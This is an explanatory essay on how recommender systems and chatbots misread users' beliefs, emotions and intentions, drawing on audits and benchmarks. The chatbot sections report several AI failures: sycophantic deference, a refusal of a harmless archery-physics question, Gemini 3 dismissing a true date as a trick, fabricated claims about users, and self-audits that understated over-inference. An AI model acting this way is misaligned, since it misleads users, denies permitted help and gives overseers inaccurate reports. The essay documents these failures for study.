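A person can see a robot arm heading for the wrong cup and push against it. The mistakes of a recommender system, the software that picks the next video, post or advertisement, are harder to notice because the user never sees what the system would have shown if it had guessed better. Most of its picks are interventions, since nobody asked for them, and it bases them on what the user has clicked on, watched and searched for.

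### From clicks to a ranking

Some of this evidence is explicit, such as a like, and some is implicit, such as watching a video to the end. A recommender condenses it into a profile of the user, which is a list of numbers u, and compares that with a similar list v for each item. In a standard version, which Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) use in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, each item gets a score:

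score = exp(u · v)

Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. The chance that the person picks an item from a set is the item's score divided by the sum of all the scores. Suppose each profile has only two numbers, one for illness and one for cooking, and a user's profile is (1, 0.5). An article on cancer, (1, 0), scores 2.7 and a recipe, (0, 1), scores 1.6, so the predicted chance that she chooses the article is 62%. If she opens a few such articles and her illness number rises to 2, the chance rises to 82%. The recommender then shows her whatever scores highest.

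A recommender's profile of a user predicts behaviour but doesn't represent what the user believes. A man who believes that NASA faked the moon landings and a teacher who collects videos making that claim for a lesson can therefore end up with the same profile.

A small amount of activity is enough to change a feed. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) set up automated TikTok accounts. Each searched for a topic, watched the first 25 results, and then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed on the accounts that searched for them, and fitness reached 38%. On accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and sports betting and fitness made up 1.5% each. Because the accounts had no real users, the tests can't show whether TikTok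 judged a person's interests correctly.

### One click pattern, two states of mind

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that predicting what someone will click on cannot replace finding out what they want. What people want is a mental state that the data do not contain, so a system has to infer it from their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to sonar, where a submarine's crew measure how long each sound takes to return and need physics to turn those times into distances. A recommender similarly needs psychology to work out from people's behaviour what they want.

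One example is a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so has always bought only a few small bags. The pantry orders bigger bags, the owner eats them, and the pantry orders more. More data would not help, because the pantry already correctly predicts what the owner will eat.

If a user opens six of ten articles about skin cancer in one evening, she may be curious, perhaps because she is training as a nurse. She may also have found a mole and believe she is ill.

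| | Curious | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such readers | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of opening each article | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of saving an article after opening it | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value to the reader of opening one more | +1 | −3 |

Both kinds of reader open articles at the same rate, so six clicks, or any other number, leave the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3. A recommender that predicts a 60% click rate is right about both kinds. But the more likely kind gains 1 from opening another article, while the other kind loses 3. The average value of one more opened article is therefore 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so showing it does more harm than good on average.

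Kleinberg and colleagues recommend comparing clicks with less automatic behaviour, such as reading to the end or leaving a comment. Suppose the user in this example saved none of the six articles. The chance of that is 0.016 for a curious reader and 0.53 for a worried one, so the probability that she is worried rises from 0.30 to 0.94. This result depends on the assumption about saving. If she is a curious reader who has never noticed the save button, the model is misspecified, and each further article she opens without saving raises the probability it wrongly assigns to worry. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest surveying a small sample of users about what they want and applying the pattern to everyone else.

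Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook's feed. For white users in the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and the reverse held for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. When asked which posts they would like to see, people valued both groups' posts equally. The pattern did not appear in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore attribute it to quick, automatic clicking. A laboratory experiment supports this explanation, since time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

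A survey answer may be no better a guide to what people want than a click, because people may say they want documentaries and still enjoy quiz shows more. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose deliberately, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some assumption about how choices relate to preferences is unavoidable. Treating every click as a sign of what someone wants is also an assumption, and Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that it fails whenever psychological biases drive people's choices.

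### When worry counts as interest

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, examined the Facebook feed of a young mother it calls Joanna. One of her parents died of cancer, and health is a sensitive subject for her. EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021) reports that about one in five of the more than 2,000 ads she received over two months were about health, and many of those featured terminally ill children or fertility problems. Facebook had assigned her 21 health-related "interests", including "oncology", "genetic disorder" and "spinal muscular atrophy".

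The list may well be an accurate record of what held her attention, but the recommender wrongly treated attention as a wish for more. Joanna's case is mainly about a misread emotion, though beliefs can matter too, since someone who searches for symptoms may think they have the disease.

When Joanna switched off the health interests, Facebook inferred new ones, such as "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". The number of disturbing ads rose and fell, and after two months it had almost returned to its starting level. She asked Facebook what data the ads were based on and got no meaningful answer, so the cause remains a guess. The evidence also comes from only one user, with no comparison account.

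Neither Joanna's list nor the TikTok audit gives an error rate for interest profiles. The Facebook audit comes closer because it compared rankings with what users said they wanted, but it measured a gap between groups of friends, not how often the feed was wrong. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to ask a sample of users whether they have paid attention to each interest on their own lists and whether they want more of it. For "oncology", Joanna would presumably answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

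These errors are more dangerous for people with a mental illness. Milton and Chancellor (2022), in *The Users Aren't Alright*, give the example of an Amazon page for a chemical that people have used for suicide. The page recommended a second product, and the two have no use together except suicide. Another page, for a caffeine supplement, recommended an appetite suppressant and a weight-loss supplement, which could encourage someone with an eating disorder. They also cite a study of the Blue Whale challenge, which urges people to harm themselves. The study found signs of contagion in posts and comments on YouTube and Twitter, which both rely heavily on recommendations.

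Amazon's system may have predicted these purchases correctly, since it presumably learned the pairings from earlier buyers. If so, better goal inference would only make it recommend them more reliably. Milton and Chancellor suggest barring some products from recommendations altogether. This requires no guess about anyone's state of mind, unlike detecting illness from people's behaviour, which also raises privacy problems. Their position paper does not measure how many people such recommendations harm.

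### Whether "not interested" works

Most platforms have a button for rejecting a recommendation. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* tested YouTube's with data from 22,722 volunteers. Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say* reports that the data covered 567 million recommendations, and that "Don't recommend channel" cut similar unwanted videos by 43%, removing a video from the watch history by 29%, "dislike" by 12% and "not interested" by 11%. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3% had noticed no change after using the controls, 27.6% said the unwanted videos had stopped, and 23% had seen them stop and then return. One participant who had tried to get rid of medical videos was flooded with them a month later.

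Comparing people who press different buttons can mislead, because the most annoyed users may choose differently from the rest. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) avoided this problem by giving users a new button that pressed a randomly assigned YouTube control in the background. "Don't recommend this channel" led to the suggestions least like the videos users had rejected.

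On TikTok, "Not Interested" worked much better. Kaplan and colleagues copied one account's viewing history to several others, then varied how the accounts behaved. In the cooking test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for an account that kept watching them, 16% for one that skipped them and 4.75% for one that marked each "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no history. In 15 further runs across the three topics, the button worked better than skipping in ten and made no clear difference in the other five.

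The 84% reduction on TikTok and the 11% on YouTube are hard to compare. The TikTok accounts pressed the button on every video their software classified as on topic. People are less diligent, and many may never find the button, because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press. Panoptykon Foundation's *Algorithms of trauma 2* (2023) concludes that Facebook's buttons for hiding content don't work as promised. That study followed one user, who received more than 2,500 suggested posts in under two months, according to the foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023).

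Kaplan and colleagues then had some TikTok accounts start watching the rejected topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It returned less often among accounts that had used "Not Interested". They call the topic's return a relapse, but whether it is an error depends on the user. The same record could come from someone who got tired of recipes and now wants them again, or from someone trying to give up gambling who doesn't want to see betting videos. The robot arm that Aronson and Short analysed had the opposite fault of holding on to an old goal for too long. A platform could keep updating quickly on most topics and still let an explicit refusal stand until the user withdraws it.

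### Clicks meant for the algorithm

Users also have beliefs about the recommender. Suppose a woman enjoys cat videos now and then. Watching one is worth 3 to her and skipping it is worth 1. But she believes that if she watches, her next ten videos will all be about cats, worth 1 each, and that otherwise they will be a mixture, worth 2 each. Watching is therefore worth 3 + 10 = 13 to her and skipping is worth 1 + 20 = 21, so she skips, and the recommender records that she does not like cat videos. Her belief about how the algorithm works changes her behaviour even if it is false.

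People sometimes change how they use a recommender system to shape what it shows them later. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call this strategization and contrast it with naive behaviour, which depends only on the item at hand. They recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. Those told about likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those told about listening time, although both groups heard songs from the same pool.

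Half of the participants also knew from the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped more songs within the first five seconds and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster.

Some of the difference, but not all of it, is probably due to people doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People who were told only about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people who were told nothing, although their instructions did not mention those buttons. Those expecting recommendations also clicked more on the player's other controls, which none of the instructions mentioned. The effect on listening time was weaker. People who thought listening time counted varied it more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically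 significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported doing something similar on real platforms. Some ignore things they like so that they won't be shown too many of them, use private browsing, or keep separate accounts for different moods. Engadget reports that some of Mozilla's volunteers watched videos while logged out or through a VPN, which disguises where a user is connecting from.

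A recommender has the wrong model of its users if it assumes they click without thinking about how the click will affect later recommendations. If it changes how it uses likes and people find out, the number of likes may change even though nobody's taste has. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) studies a platform that learns by Bayesian updating while its users adapt to the way it learns. Reddy and colleagues estimated what players believed about a spacecraft's controls before inferring where they wanted to go. A recommender could similarly estimate what users believe a click does before inferring what they like, though it would be simpler to tell them what each button does.

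### Corrections for viewers who were not wrong

On 15 April 2019, people watching the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral on YouTube saw an Encyclopaedia Britannica extract about the September 11 attacks under the live streams of France 24, CBS News and NBC News. YouTube had introduced these information panels the year before to counter conspiracy theories. When the journalist Joshua Benton (2019) asked Google about the extract, a spokesperson replied that algorithms trigger the panels and "sometimes make the wrong call". YouTube removed the Britannica extract within an hour.

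Accounts differ on why YouTube showed a September 11 panel on livestreams of the Notre-Dame fire. Bergen (2019) writes in *YouTube Served Notre-Dame Livestreams With Text About 9/11 Terrorism Attacks* that the software mistook the smoke in Paris for footage from 2001. Axios calls the cause unclear in *YouTube's bogus Notre Dame-9/11 connection* (2019). Benton also found the panel on footage of New York from 1976, a rocket launch and a stream of study music.

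YouTube's policy was to attach a panel to every video on a listed topic, whatever view the video took. The system therefore treated the whole audience as at risk because of the subject, without estimating what any particular viewer believed. That is defensible for a video about the moon landings, where the extract is at least relevant and people who already know the facts can skip it. On the Notre-Dame streams, the system also got the topic wrong. Early indications pointed to renovation work on the roof, but the panel gave viewers a reason to suspect terrorism. A panel meant to counter false beliefs may therefore have created some, though none of these reports measured how many viewers were misled.

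Mike Caulfield, whom Benton quotes, criticised the wording of the panels. They linked to an article about the attacks rather than one about the conspiracy theories, so viewers had to guess why the panels were there. If the panels had named the false claim they were meant to counter, people watching the cathedral burn could have seen at once that YouTube's software had made a mistake.

### Guesses that generative models pass on

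Recommenders increasingly use language models to rewrite searches, label content and choose items for new users. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), by Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, describes what can go wrong. When they asked GPT-4o for fashion products for a 25-year-old trader at the investment firm Citadel, it suggested a men's watch and men's clothes. When it listed autobiographies for a 55-year-old male farmer in Oklahoma, it seemed to assume his politics. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to expand the search "food for short men", it assumed the user might want to grow taller.

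These are cases of over-inference, because the model adds a claim about the user that the evidence does not support. The user may never see the rewritten search, but later parts of the system rely on it. Suppose that 70% of young traders are men. If the model passes on that figure, the next step can mix men's and women's suggestions or stick to things that anyone might wear. If it passes on "men's fashion" instead, the next step treats every young trader as a man, and the whole list is wrong for the 30% who are not. A chatbot that stores such a guess in its memory can also carry it into later conversations.

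Herlihy and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful encourages them to answer confidently when they know little about the user. Instructions to be positive can make this worse. When prompted for an uplifting tone, GPT-4o captioned a picture of used syringes with a call to keep communities "clean and green". A safety filter that checks only the caption would let the picture through, perhaps to someone recovering from addiction.

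The paper's remedies include passing along users' own words, prompting models to express uncertainty, and switching to an older kind of recommender when a request doesn't suit a language model. Its examples come from GPT-4o and other models of that time, and it gives no error rates, so it is better evidence of how a wrong guess spreads than of how often current systems make one.

### When a poor recommendation is hard to ignore

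Most of these mistakes do little harm. A user can scroll past a dull video or an unwanted recipe in a second or two, and in Kaplan and colleagues' test, skipping alone cut cooking videos by nearly half. A recommender that took no risks would also never show anyone anything unexpected.

Ignoring a bad recommendation doesn't always prevent harm. The smart pantry's owner struggles because they can't ignore Doritos. Joanna could scroll past an ad about a dying child, but by then it had already reminded her of her parent's death. Other people may also see an ad, and Kirsten Ostherr of Rice University points out in The Markup's *How Big Pharma Finds Sick Users on Facebook* (2021) that ads for an illness can expose information about the person whose screen they appear on. People also can't decide what to do about a friend's post if the feed has pushed it too far down for them to see.

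Sometimes the damage comes from recommendations that the user accepts. Chee and colleagues model a platform that never recommends anything harmful, although its users can find harmful things elsewhere. The chance that they do so is:

chance of harm = (1 − chance of clicking a recommendation) × (harmful items' share of the total score)

If people's tastes never changed, showing the highest-scoring items would both maximise clicks and minimise harm, because a user who clicks on a recommendation isn't looking elsewhere. Adding a penalty for harm to the recommender's objective would then change nothing. But suppose each choice moves the user's profile towards the chosen item. Say 80% of visits end in a click and harmful items have 10% of the total score, so the chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. Harmless diet videos raise clicks to 85%, but they also shift the user's tastes until pages promoting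 starvation and other harmful items have 30% of the score. The chance of harm is now 0.15 × 0.3, or 4.5%, but the platform's figures show only the increase in clicks.

Chee and colleagues designed recommenders that allow for such shifts in taste and tested them on simulated users built from real film ratings. They used parental guidelines to determine which films counted as harmful. These recommenders did up to 77% better than the alternatives on a measure that combines clicks and harm. The simulation had to assume how fast real people's tastes shift in this way.

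## Dialogue agents that misjudge what a user believes, feels or knows

Users can tell a dialogue agent, such as a chatbot, what they believe and how they feel, whereas they can only click on a recommendation, watch it or scroll past. This should make their beliefs and feelings easier to judge, but a chatbot can still dispute a plain statement of belief or give it too much weight. When a user has said very little, the chatbot may assume the rest.

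### Correcting a belief instead of acknowledging it

The most direct way to check whether a language model has registered a user's belief is to state the belief and ask the model to report it. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Belief in the Machine* with a benchmark called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation). They took 500 true sentences from reference works in ten fields and altered each slightly to make a false counterpart. For example, a sentence tracing QR codes to Japan became one tracing them to the UK. They inserted the 1,000 sentences into 13 question templates to make 13,000 questions.

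One template is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is a statement. The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The correct answer is always yes, even if p is false, because the user has just stated the belief. In another template, "I believe that p. Is it true that p?", the correct answer depends on the facts. A model can do well on both only if it keeps what the user believes separate from what is true. GPT-4o failed to do this when a user said they believed that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. Instead of acknowledging the belief, it answered that it was undeterminable whether the user held it.

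The first 15 models tested acknowledged an average of 92.1% of users' true beliefs but only 54.4% of their false ones. When the false belief belonged to someone else, as in "James believes that p", they acknowledged 80.7%. The published study extended the test to 24 models, including GPT-4o, which scored 98.2% on true beliefs and 64.4% on false ones. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the average drop separately for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and for GPT-4o and later models.

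| | Drop for the user's own false beliefs | Drop for someone else's false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Models before GPT-4o | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later models | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The later models can clearly represent a false belief, since they have little trouble reporting Mary's, but they make mistakes when "I" replaces "Mary". One likely reason is that users who say something false usually benefit from a correction, so training has made models quick to correct them. "Do I believe that p?" is also an odd question, and some people would take it as a request to check p. Suzgun and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting "undeterminable" as well as "yes" in a variant that asks "Do I really believe that p?"

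James Zou, who led the study, gives a more natural example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user mentions believing that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe is in use. According to Zou, ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth and asks for more context. Someone who wanted a fact loses little. But a patient who is afraid she has cancer might ask a chatbot to write down for her doctor what she thinks is wrong. If it writes down what is medically likely instead, the doctor never learns of her fear. KaBLE does not show that such a case has happened, because it only scores multiple-choice answers.

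The models in the study are now old, and their scores may not hold for models released since. Zou reports that the reasoning models among them had the same difficulty, so thinking for longer was not enough to overcome it. The closest evidence on newer models concerns a related question, whether they adopt a user's false belief, and models from the same company can differ enormously in this.

### When the chatbot's information is out of date

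KaBLE assumes that the model has the facts right and the user may not, but one of Suzgun and colleagues' examples shows how this assumption can fail. A user told GPT-4o that they believed Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The user was right, but GPT-4o's knowledge predated the announcement, and it would not even confirm that the user believed this.

A more stubborn case followed in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, describes how the model rejected his statement that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and Karpathy had left its search tool off. When he showed it articles and images from 2025, it dismissed them as fabricated. The Hans India's *Gemini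 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his post on X, which said the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Once it could search the web, Gemini 3 accepted the date, said it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock" and, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, apologised.

As in the pill-box example, an outdated record made a true statement look false. Unlike the care robot, Gemini 3 also misjudged Karpathy's intentions. It treated his statement as a trick, which implied that he knew what year it was and was deliberately giving the wrong one.

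A calculation with invented numbers shows why more articles did not help. Suppose an assistant starts out almost certain that the year is 2024 and assigns a 2% chance to the user joking.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance that he shows articles from 2025 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 2025 and he is honest | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| It is 2024 and he is joking | 0.020 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| It is 2024 and he is honest | 0.979 | 0 | 0 |

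The articles rule out the third explanation but don't distinguish between the first two, because someone determined to play a joke could forge them. The probability of a joke therefore rises from 2% to 95%, and a second batch of articles doesn't change it. A search result could distinguish between them because the user has no control over it. A better prior would also have helped, since companies release models some time after the training data ends and people go on using them for months. If the assistant had started with an 80% probability that the year was 2025, the same articles would have raised it above 99%. Language models don't work through a table like this, but Gemini 3's replies fit the pattern.

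*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case similar to Karpathy's. When asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, the model treated the text in its written reasoning as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025.

The mistake only annoyed Karpathy a little. An editing tool that mistakes news for fiction could do more harm, because nothing would prompt it to check whether the sentences it improves are still true. Putting today's date in the model's instructions would prevent this particular mistake, but the model would still not know what else has changed since its training ended.

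### Too much agreement and too little

Gemini 3 over-corrected. The opposite fault is sycophancy, and training a model out of one can push it towards the other. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured both faults in three small open models, LLaMA2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Its sycophancy test used questions in which the user asserts something false. Its over-correction test used 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong and added a hint from the user, who suggested the right answer but admitted to being unsure.

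| Method | Right answers despite the user's false claim (LLaMA2 / Mistral / Qwen2.5) | Valid corrections accepted (LLaMA2 / Mistral / Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 4.2% / 9.3% / 7.5% | 75.2% / 60.9% / 73.3% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 20.1% / 23.8% / 21.6% | 35.2% / 27.4% / 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 28.0% / 31.4% / 37.0% | 47.8% / 35.9% / 50.2% |
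| SMART | 48.4% / 42.6% / 50.3% | 72.1% / 64.8% / 79.6% |

Without the false claim, the models answered between 48% and 57% of the questions correctly. With step-by-step prompting, they did well in the second column only because they agreed with nearly everything the user said, true or false. Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of disagreeing with users' mistakes, made them somewhat better at resisting false claims. But the fine-tuned models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections, so they seem to have learned to distrust users in general.

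SMART, the method Beigi and colleagues propose, rewards each step of a model's reasoning for reducing uncertainty about the right answer. It did well on both tests, so the trade-off is avoidable, at least in models of this size. The table doesn't include acceptance rates for the untreated models, so it is hard to tell how much fine-tuning lowered those rates. Step-by-step prompting is the closest to a baseline because it leaves the model itself unchanged. All three models are several generations old.

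*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) found a similar pattern in much newer models. It tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, on multiple-choice questions, adding a statement in favour of one answer and varying who made it. When a user and a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert, made the same claims, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the source's 98% of the time. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer only 21% of the time, but this was not clearly an improvement, because it adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time. In half of these cases the model had started out wrong and the added statement was right.

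When Shapira and colleagues prompted models not to defer to users, the models also became less willing to learn from good sources, which the prompt did not mention. Across the four models, the drops in deference and in willingness to learn correlated at 0.87. In open-weight models, the researchers also removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy. This left most other abilities intact but made the models less responsive to reliable corrections.

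These findings suggest that sycophancy has less to do with seeking approval than the word implies. The same false claim swayed the models far more when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. A user's claim had somewhat more influence than a neutral third party's, but it made little difference whether the model expected its answer to be seen by the user or only by a private grader. A model trying to please the user should have answered differently when only the grader would see. Much of the problem seems to be that models give unsupported claims too much weight as evidence.

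How much weight would be right? Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the assistant is 80% confident in the first. Someone who is right in a fraction r of such cases favours the second. The odds of the second answer are then:

odds = (0.2 × r) / (0.8 × (1 − r))

The odds favor the second answer only if r is above 0.8, so the assistant should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds its own confidence. If a user is right 60% of the time, the second answer has a 27% probability of being correct, and the assistant should keep its own. If a textbook is right 98% of the time, the probability is 92%. A good assistant would respond very differently to the two. Opus 5's rates differ by only six percentage points, and Sonnet 5's by twenty. The rates combine cases of good and bad advice, so they do not show which model ended up with more right answers.

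They also don't show how often people are harmed. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* covered 119 papers on the mental health risks of chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. It concluded that how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users remain unclear. For now, people mostly infer the risk from benchmarks, though it is plausible, especially when someone asks about a medicine.

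### Comfort that nobody asked for

Chatbots also guess at users' feelings and intentions. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its March announcement of an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, OpenAI admits that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could come across as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The company also singles out that model's habit of telling people to stop and take a breath.

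In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them that they are not broken, and later adds that none of its explanations make them unlovable. The user hadn't suggested either thing, and may have been miserable or just casually complaining. If they were just complaining, the reassurance responds to distress they don't feel, and it is slightly insulting because it implies that they might have been broken.

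GPT-5.3 Instant leaves out that opening and starts with the city's dating culture, although it also soon says that the problem usually isn't the person. It adds that the user is moving to New York soon and, judging by how they talk about relationships, wants authenticity and depth. Neither claim follows from the one-line question. ChatGPT may have taken them from earlier conversations, in which case they could be correct, but a reader of the example can't tell. The update removed one unwarranted assumption about the user's emotions, though the reply may still infer too much.

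In the other example, which is about intent, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first says it can't help anyone hit a real target at long range, then lists safe alternatives, and finally asks whether this is for a game, a story, physics or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's weight and the distance. The older model attributed a possibly dangerous goal to someone whose question gave little sign of one. Asking about the purpose first would have been reasonable, but the model asked only after a long explanation of what it would not do.

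OpenAI documents only annoyance here, based on user feedback. It chose the examples itself and gives no figures for how often either version misjudged someone's mood or purpose. The percentages in the announcement concern factual errors. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the case is useful mainly as a clear example of this kind of mistake.

### Noticing distress and acting on it

A chatbot that stopped commenting on feelings would annoy fewer people but miss some who were in danger. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests of six major models by Mpathic, a Seattle company. For the suicide test, clinicians wrote 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers, but had trouble when the signs of risk were subtle or emerged slowly over a long conversation. These are errors of attribution, since the chatbot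 fails to work out the person's state of mind.

A chatbot can also recognise that a user is in crisis and still give incomplete help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. They also listed what a good reply to each conversation should do, such as recognising the crisis, calming the situation or naming a suitable helpline, and weighted each item by importance. The typical model earned 82.5% of the weight for recognising the crisis, 70.3% for pointing to help and 46.0% for calming the situation.

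In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the steps that the clinicians had specified for getting the person help. For the best model the figure was 15.9%. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, usually a crisis line or an emergency service. The other 5.5% offered none, so roughly 2% of recognised crises (5.5% of 35.3%) ended without any such offer. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a report for TIME, summarises the result as a frequent failure to refer users to resources, which is true of the particular resources the clinicians wanted but not of referrals in general.

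The final replies were worse than that figure suggests. In 18% of the incomplete conversations, the last reply gave no way to get help. In some of these, the chatbot had mentioned one earlier but didn't repeat it. A real user could scroll up to find the number, but someone in a crisis may not think to do so.

Most of this is a failure to act, which a better reading of the user's emotions would not fix, but misreading the user still plays a part. The 35.3% figure excludes every conversation in which the model failed a recognition criterion. Judging by the number of models, conversations and runs, that was about a third of the total. Some of those failures may be a matter of wording, because the clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply had to name the distress or could show recognition in other ways. Others are clearer, as with Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest-scoring model, which met only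 about a fifth of the recognition criteria.

The models may also have judged the danger differently from the clinicians. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own incomplete replies next to replies that contained the missing element. The models usually preferred their own, although they could nearly always identify which reply met the criterion when they were given it. When the missing element was a resource, they explicitly defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their explanations. A model that detects a user's distress but considers it less urgent than the clinicians do has still made a judgement about that user's state of mind, which may be wrong. Rein and colleagues leave open whose judgement of urgency should prevail. The average score was nearly the same when users were planning to harm themselves as when they were already doing it, which is not encouraging.

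One model's safety filter reacted to the wrong signal. It returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those in which the user was planning suicide. A test that rewards refusals would have scored all these empty replies as successes.

None of this measures harm to real people. The conversations are simulations, the resources are American, and longer replies tend to score higher because they have more room to meet the criteria. But the failure is specific enough to work on. ChatGPT now lets a user name a trusted person, whom it can contact if the user seems to be in distress. This gives ChatGPT a way to act once it has recognised a crisis. Chatterjee (2026) points out in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone already in crisis may find the feature difficult to set up.

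### Filling in a stranger's profile

Chatbots with a memory may store things about a user that the user never said. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) built a benchmark, MirageBench, to measure how much of what models write about a user has any basis. They made up 150 people and gave each of 12 models three facts about a person, typically their job and a hobby or two. The model then had to use these facts in a personal task, such as choosing a birthday gift for the person or describing their apartment.

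Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four categories. A grounded claim repeats what the user said, and a reasonable one takes a single common-sense step from it. A stereotyped claim relies on assumptions about people like the user, and a fabricated one has no basis. For example, if a software engineer has mentioned rock climbing, the claim that she might like a chalk bag is reasonable, while the claim that she lives in a minimalist apartment is stereotyped. Stereotyped and fabricated claims both count as over-inference. A human annotator sorted 400 of the claims and agreed with the model 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

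On average, 41.6% of the claims were over-inferences, with rates ranging from 35.1% for the best model to 48.7% for the worst. Fabrication was about three times as common as stereotyping.

The average depends heavily on the tasks. Only 27.0% of claims were over-inference when the model chose a gift, compared with 57.8% when it described an apartment it knew nothing about. The model could hardly describe the apartment without inventing details, and many users who asked for this would know they were getting a guess. Letters of recommendation had the highest share of fabricated claims, because such letters conventionally praise achievements, and nobody had mentioned any. The 41.6% figure measures unsupported claims rather than errors. A claim counts as unsupported even if it happens to match the invented person's full profile, because a real assistant would not have known that information.

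The models could identify the limits of their evidence when asked. Sun and colleagues also told them just to list what could be inferred from the three facts, with the evidence for each inference, and only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were wrong. As with the role-playing models, which could identify what a character had heard but did not produce dialogue consistent with it, the original task did not elicit an ability the models had.

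Sun and colleagues had 12 models audit their own claims, and the models that reported less over-inference tended to do more of it. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13.0%, but had the highest actual rate, 48.7%. Kimi-K2.5 reported 58.2% and had 43.1%. The rank correlation between reported and actual rates was −0.60, though this is uncertain with so few models. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship, but even then the self-reports would be useless for choosing between models.

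The audits were more useful for comparing replies from a single model. When one of a model's replies contained more over-inference than usual and another contained less, the model's own audit identified the worse reply between 58% and 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A system could therefore have its model flag its own most doubtful claims for review. This only ranks the claims, and those given 70% confidence may not be correct 70% of the time.

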